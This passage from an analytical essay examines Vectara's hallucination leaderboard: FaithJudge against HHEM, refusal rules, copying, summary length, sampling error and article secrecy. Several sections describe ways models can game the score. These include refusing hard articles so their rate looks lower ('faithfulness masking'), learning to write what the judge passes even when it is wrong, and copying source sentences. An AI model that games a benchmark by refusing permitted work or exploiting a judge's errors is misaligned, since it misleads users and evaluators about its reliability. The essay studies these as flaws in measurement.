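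The researchers showed FaithJudge nine labelled FaithBench summaries of an article and asked it to judge the tenth. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% at best for the same model without labelled examples. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful summaries. It was much less predictable on benign additions, passing 50 of 84.

The researchers also compared two automatic rankings of ten models with the ranking from human labels. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order from the human labels, and the HHEM leaderboard put 16. A random order would average 22.5 such inversions, so on this evidence HHEM's ranking was better than chance but not by a wide margin.

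That comparison favors FaithJudge, because it ranked the models on the same 75 articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard ranked them on its full set. Some of the 16 inversions may come from the difference in articles and not from the judge. Bao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FaithJudge, had reported that the human ranking "generally" aligned with the leaderboard's, and they listed Llama 3.1 70B third of the ten models and Qwen2.5-7B seventh. That agreement evidently didn't hold for the April 2025 table, where Qwen was well ahead, with a hallucination rate of 2.8% against Llama's 5.0%, though the annotators had found unwanted hallucinations in 73% of Qwen's summaries and 48% of Llama's.

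Vectara uses FaithJudge for its second, broader leaderboard. In the July 2025 version of Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), an updated DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth of 46 models and GPT-4o ranked fifteenth. On the FaithBench articles alone, R1 had 15 bad summaries out of 72 and GPT-4o had 29. The order was reversed in the August HHEM figures, which were 7.7% for the updated R1 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. FaithJudge's leniency towards benign additions may explain part of this difference. The prompts may also explain part of it, because the one used with FaithJudge forbids models to infer anything and the one used for the HHEM figures did not.

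FaithJudge has two main limits. It needs labelled summaries of every article, which ties it to a small, fixed collection of 511 items, and it still relies on one judge. Tamber and colleagues tried three different language models as the judge. They found little sign that the models rated their own answers more highly, but the totals varied widely. For the same set of responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three judges counted 31, 52 and 71 hallucinated responses. A majority vote improved agreement with people on some of the collections, but the researchers kept the single judge to save computing costs. FaithJudge is also open to the "echo chamber" objection that Vectara raised against such judges in 2024.

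The main leaderboard hasn't adopted FaithJudge. Vectara kept the commercial HHEM as the judge when it rebuilt the leaderboard in November 2025, probably because FaithJudge needs summaries labelled by people. The new test has over 7,700 articles, and FaithBench used eleven people to label summaries of 75.

### Who owns the judge

Vectara designs the test, sells HHEM, the model that does the judging, and has entered its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which ranked fifth in August 2025. Vectara ended its November 2025 announcement by offering readers HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations.

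Vectara's scoring of its own model is an obvious conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence of bias. The Prompt criticises the judge's opacity and doesn't accuse Vectara of favouring its own model. A company could still gain an unintended advantage if it used HHEM's scores while developing a summariser, because the summariser could learn to write in ways that HHEM tends to pass, including when HHEM is wrong. In the same README that lists Mockingbird, Vectara states that none of the models chosen had trained on its judge's output. If that covers Mockingbird, it rules out the most direct way to gain that advantage.

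Vectara has also given conflicting accounts of which judge it used. According to the 2025 READMEs, the commercial HHEM-2.1 produced the rankings, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* says HHEM-2.1-Open did. If Vectara used the open model, anyone could have downloaded it, run it on the published summaries and checked every score in the table, including Mockingbird's. Checking scores from the commercial model would have required access to Vectara's paid service. In either case, outsiders could read Mockingbird's summaries and label them by hand, which they can't do for any model on the new leaderboard because its articles are private.

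## Refusals, copying, length and the choice of articles

Even a judge that made no mistakes could produce a misleading ranking, because the hallucination rate also depends on which articles Vectara picks, which of them a model summarizes, and how much the model writes about each one.

### The 831-document rule

To keep refusals from influencing the comparison, Vectara at first counted only the 831 of its 1,000 documents that all twelve models had summarised. If PaLM Chat declined to summarise a news story because it mentioned a violent act, the story was excluded for every other model too, so PaLM Chat gained no advantage.

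The drawback is that the model that refuses most often has the most influence over which documents all the others are tested on. Google's PaLM Chat answered 88.8% of the documents and its PaLM answered 92.4%. The other ten models account for at most 53 refusals in total, so more than a hundred of the 169 missing documents must have been dropped only because one or both of the Google models refused them.

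This can hide differences between models that answered everything. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied at 3.0% on the shared documents. Both had summarised the full set, so Vectara could also compare them there, and it noted under the table that Turbo was "around 0.3% worse". That gap is about three documents in a thousand, nearly all of them among the 169 that the rule had removed. It could easily be chance, but the main table did not show it. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) quoted the note in full while naming the two models joint leaders.

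Vectara still gave the figure of 831 documents in August 2025, but its published rates show that this can't have been right for every model. A rate calculated on 831 documents has to be a whole number of bad summaries divided by 831. Seven bad summaries give 0.84%, which rounds to 0.8%, and eight give 0.96%, which rounds to 1.0%, yet Mockingbird-2-Echo scored 0.9%. GPT-4o's 1.5% is impossible for the same reason. A different rounding method wouldn't explain the rates, because the August table contains all 24 rates from 1.1% to 3.4% in steps of a tenth, and only 20 whole numbers of bad summaries fit in that range.

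Vectara most likely scored at least some of the later models on a different number of documents. If so, the protection against refusals had already weakened before Vectara dropped the rule. Kimi-K2, for example, ranked sixth that August despite many refusals. Two of the original twelve rates, 5.6% for Llama 2 7B and 12.1% for PaLM, also can't come from 831 documents under ordinary rounding, so the count may have been slightly off from the start.

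Vectara's definition of a refusal was also crude. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the company tracked refusals by counting replies of five words or fewer. A polite refusal in a full sentence, such as the seven-word one in the new prompt, is longer than that, so it would have passed as a summary unless Vectara filtered it out some other way.

### Scoring each model on the articles it answers

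Under the rule Vectara adopted in November 2025, one model's refusals no longer reduce the number of articles used to test the others, but a model can still improve its own hallucination rate by refusing articles it would have summarized inaccurately.

Two models in Vectara's March 2026 table, Microsoft's small Phi-4 and the data company Snowflake's Arctic, show how much this could matter.

| Model | Hallucination rate, August 2025 | Answer rate, August 2025 | Hallucination rate, March 2026 | Answer rate, March 2026 | Rank, March 2026 |
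|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.7% | 100% | 3.7% | 80.7% | 4th |
| Snowflake Arctic | 3.0% | 100% | 4.3% | 62.7% | 6th |

Arctic ranked sixth although it gave no summary for more than a third of the articles. Its rate on the full set would have been

$$\text{full rate} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{rate on answered articles} + (1 - \text{answer rate}) \times \text{rate on refused articles}$$

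If Arctic had hallucinated on 20% of the articles it refused, its rate across all the articles would have been about 10.2% (0.627 × 4.3% + 0.373 × 20%). That is level with models that Vectara had singled out at the launch for rates above 10%. On the same assumption, Phi-4's rate would have risen from 3.7% to about 6.8%.

The 20% is invented, and nobody outside Vectara can check it. If the refused articles were no harder than the rest, Arctic's rate would stay at 4.3%. But there are reasons to suspect they were harder. Both models had summarised all the old, short articles, so they weren't generally reluctant to summarise. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, which is more than some older models can take in at once, and Vectara found that hallucination rates rise with an article's length and complexity. Phi-4's rate also fell on a test that Vectara had designed to be harder, as one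 would expect if it had skipped the difficult articles.

*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports similar evidence from another kind of test. It examined how well models find and reason about facts in very long texts, with and without an instruction not to make things up. With the instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness looked nearly perfect in the same conditions where it failed completely to extract the facts, because it had stopped answering. The paper calls this "faithfulness masking" and notes that a model that refuses every question scores 100% on faithfulness. Vectara's new prompt also tells models to add nothing and gives them a ready-made refusal, so it may encourage the same behaviour.

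In its November 2025 announcement, Vectara acknowledged that a model could keep its hallucination rate low by skipping the hard texts, but replied that its answer rate would then fall. That is true, and the table lists Arctic's answer rate as 62.7%, but answer rate does not affect a model's rank. Vectara also left models with answer rates below 95% out of its launch chart of the top 25, a cutoff that would have excluded both Arctic and Phi-4. By March 2026, both were in the top six of the full table.

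The cut-off is the better of the two remedies. If a model answers 95% of the articles with a 4% hallucination rate, and would have hallucinated on a fifth of the rest, its rate across all the articles would be 4.8%. Refusing still gives it an advantage, but a much smaller one than Arctic's. Counting every refusal as a hallucination would penalize some correct refusals, since the prompt asks models to refuse when a text is unreadable or has too little content. Vectara could apply its own cut-off to the main table.

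### Copying the source

The Prompt objected that a program that pastes the article back as its summary can't hallucinate, because it adds nothing. It also said that models that copy seem to do better on the test, while those that write more detailed summaries in their own words may be judged unfairly.

When asked in 2023 whether such a copying model would score 100%, Vectara answered "Absolutely" and added that the quality of a summary is "a separate and orthogonal task" that needs its own evaluation. By August 2025 it had also argued that it tests general-purpose models and isn't running a competition like those on Kaggle, a site where entrants tune a program to one score. A model that only copied would do badly at everything else people want from it.

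That is a good answer to the extreme case, since no developer is likely to ruin a chatbot to top the leaderboard. But copying is a matter of degree, and a model that copies whole sentences can still be useful for other work. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of a summary is copied word for word from the source, so readers can't distinguish a model that understood a passage and restated it correctly from one that copied the safest sentences.

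The old articles made this worse because many were very short. Half had no more than about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer, roughly the length of the Ashbourne item. A 42-word passage leaves little to condense, so a faithful summary of it is close to a copy.

The new limit of 20% of the original length stops models that obey it from pasting the whole article, but they could still paste the first fifth. News stories usually open with the main facts, so the first fifth of one would make a decent summary.

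The Prompt's second claim is harder to assess because the newsletter gives no figures for it. Paraphrasing can introduce errors that quoting can't, and it is fair to penalize a model that changes the meaning while rewording. The penalty is unfair only when HHEM flags a correct paraphrase. Anyone could have tested this on the old leaderboard by measuring how many phrases each summary shared with its source and having people check the flagged summaries.

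### Why longer summaries are at a disadvantage

Since a single error is enough to fail a summary, every additional claim is another chance to fail. If each claim has the same independent probability *p* of being unsupported, a summary with *n* claims fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each claim in a summary has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a summary of ten claims has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary of twenty has a 9.5% chance. A model that writes the longer summaries therefore gets nearly double the hallucination rate, even though it is just as accurate per claim and gives the reader twice as much information.

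Differences in summary length could account for some of the small gaps in the table. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries averaged 94.3 words and GPT-4's averaged 81.1. At the same error rate per word, that difference alone would raise a 3.0% rate to about 3.5%. This increase of 0.5 points is larger than the 0.3 points by which Turbo trailed GPT-4 on the full set.

It can't account for the large gaps. In the August 2025 table, length and hallucination rate are only loosely related:

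| Model | Average summary length in words | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 20.9 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.2 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1 | 14.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 116.0 | 4.5% |
| o1-preview | 119.3 | 3.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 201.5 | 16.1% |

Flan-T5-large, an older Google model, wrote the shortest summaries of the six and had the highest hallucination rate. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had written as much as Claude 4 Sonnet with the same number of errors per word, its rate would have risen from 0.7% to about 1.2%, still far below Claude's 4.5%. A model can evidently write long summaries and still rank first. The top model in the March 2026 table averaged 172 words, roughly twice what was typical in August 2025, though the articles were also longer by then.

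Vectara responds by publishing each model's average summary length in another column. It originally did so to show that the models hadn't scored well by giving very short answers, and says the figure is "sometimes helpful for additional context". The 20% limit in the new prompt also restrains the longest summaries, but two models can stay within it and still report very different amounts. An error rate per claim would address this problem directly, but a model could lower its rate by adding many safe statements to a summary with one serious error, so this measure would work best alongside the present rate.

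### The first set of articles

Vectara's README described the original documents as coming primarily from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. Bao and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown, with articles from six public research datasets. The largest source, with 27% of the articles, is a dataset for studying errors in summaries of BBC stories. FEVER and VitaminC, two fact-checking datasets built on Wikipedia, together supply another 37%. Bao and colleagues add that the creators of some items meant to trick language models into hallucinating.

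The leaderboard's judge, HHEM, was built on a network that had already been trained on FEVER and VitaminC. Vectara left both datasets out of one comparison for that reason when it tested HHEM-1.0 against its rivals in 2023, yet more than a third of the leaderboard's articles came from them. The leaderboard used their development portions, which researchers normally keep apart from the training data, so HHEM may not have seen the same passages before. Still, its familiarity with this kind of text makes it harder to know how well it would judge anything else.

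The set was also too small for the use people made of it. If a model has a rate *p* on *n* articles, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 1.5% on 831 documents, the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way. GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% in August 2025, so it could plausibly have had anywhere from 0.7% to 2.3% on a different batch of similar articles. That range covers every model from second place to thirty-first. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both summarised mostly the same texts, but small differences near the top still meant very little.

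With over 7,700 articles, the margin of error for the new leader's 3.3% rate is about 0.4 points. This is an improvement, especially since the models' rates are now further apart.

### Why old and new scores can't be compared

Rates mostly rose when Vectara changed the articles in November 2025, and for some models they rose a great deal.

| Model | August 2025, old articles | November 2025, new articles |
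|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning setting) | Over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Over 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro, released just before the new leaderboard, scored 13.6% and missed the top 25.

Vectara had changed the articles, the prompt and the rule for which summaries count, so the sevenfold rise in GPT-5's hallucination rate over three months doesn't mean the model became seven times less reliable. By 2026, Vectara's documentation also listed a newer version of the judge. The model's setting may differ too, because Vectara's announcement specified only "GPT-5", and the August table had listed GPT-5 at 4.9% on its minimal reasoning setting.

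No single factor can convert rates from one table to the other either, because the new test changed the order of the models as well as the level of the rates. Flash-Lite's rate hardly moved, while gpt-oss-120B's, which had been lower, at least quadrupled.

A model's overall hallucination rate depends heavily on the mix of articles that Vectara chose. A model that hallucinates on 5% of simple articles and 15% of complex ones would have a rate of 10.1% with Vectara's nearly even split, but 7% at a company whose documents are four-fifths simple. Vectara reported that rates also vary by subject, so a law firm would learn more from the results for legal articles than from the overall rate. DEV.co advises checking the results on a sample of one's own documents before choosing a model.

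Vectara pointed out that several "thinking" models, which work through a problem before replying, had hallucination rates above 10%. But the old table gives little support for the idea that thinking causes hallucinations. GPT-5 did much better there with more reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.4% without extended thinking and 4.5% with it. Perhaps long reasoning increases hallucinations only on long or technical texts. Researchers could check this by reading the flagged summaries next to their sources, if they had access to them.

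### What secrecy gains and loses

Keeping the articles private makes it harder to train a model on the test. The old documents and an open version of HHEM, the judge, were public, so a developer could have generated many summaries of each document, kept those that HHEM passed and trained a model on them. There is no evidence that anyone did. In August 2025 Vectara said such training was unlikely to become a problem because it planned to keep updating the judge and the documents. By then, however, it had used the same documents for almost two years.

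Keeping the articles secret mainly prevents developers from knowing which texts to practise on, and the protection is incomplete. Vectara's two sample texts, a news feature and a manual for a commercial chip, come from published material, so models may well have been trained on some of the other articles. This matters less than it would in a quiz, since an article doesn't contain its own ideal summary. Vectara also has to send the articles to the developers' own services to test many of the models.

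Nobody outside Vectara can repeat the FaithBench exercise on the new articles or find out what Arctic refused to summarise. DEV.co lists this loss of outside checking as a reason to avoid relying on the leaderboard for formal audits.

If Vectara released a few hundred of the 7,731 articles, with every model's summary and score, outsiders could estimate how often the judge errs and whether models refuse harder articles more often. Vectara could keep the rest private and replace the published ones.
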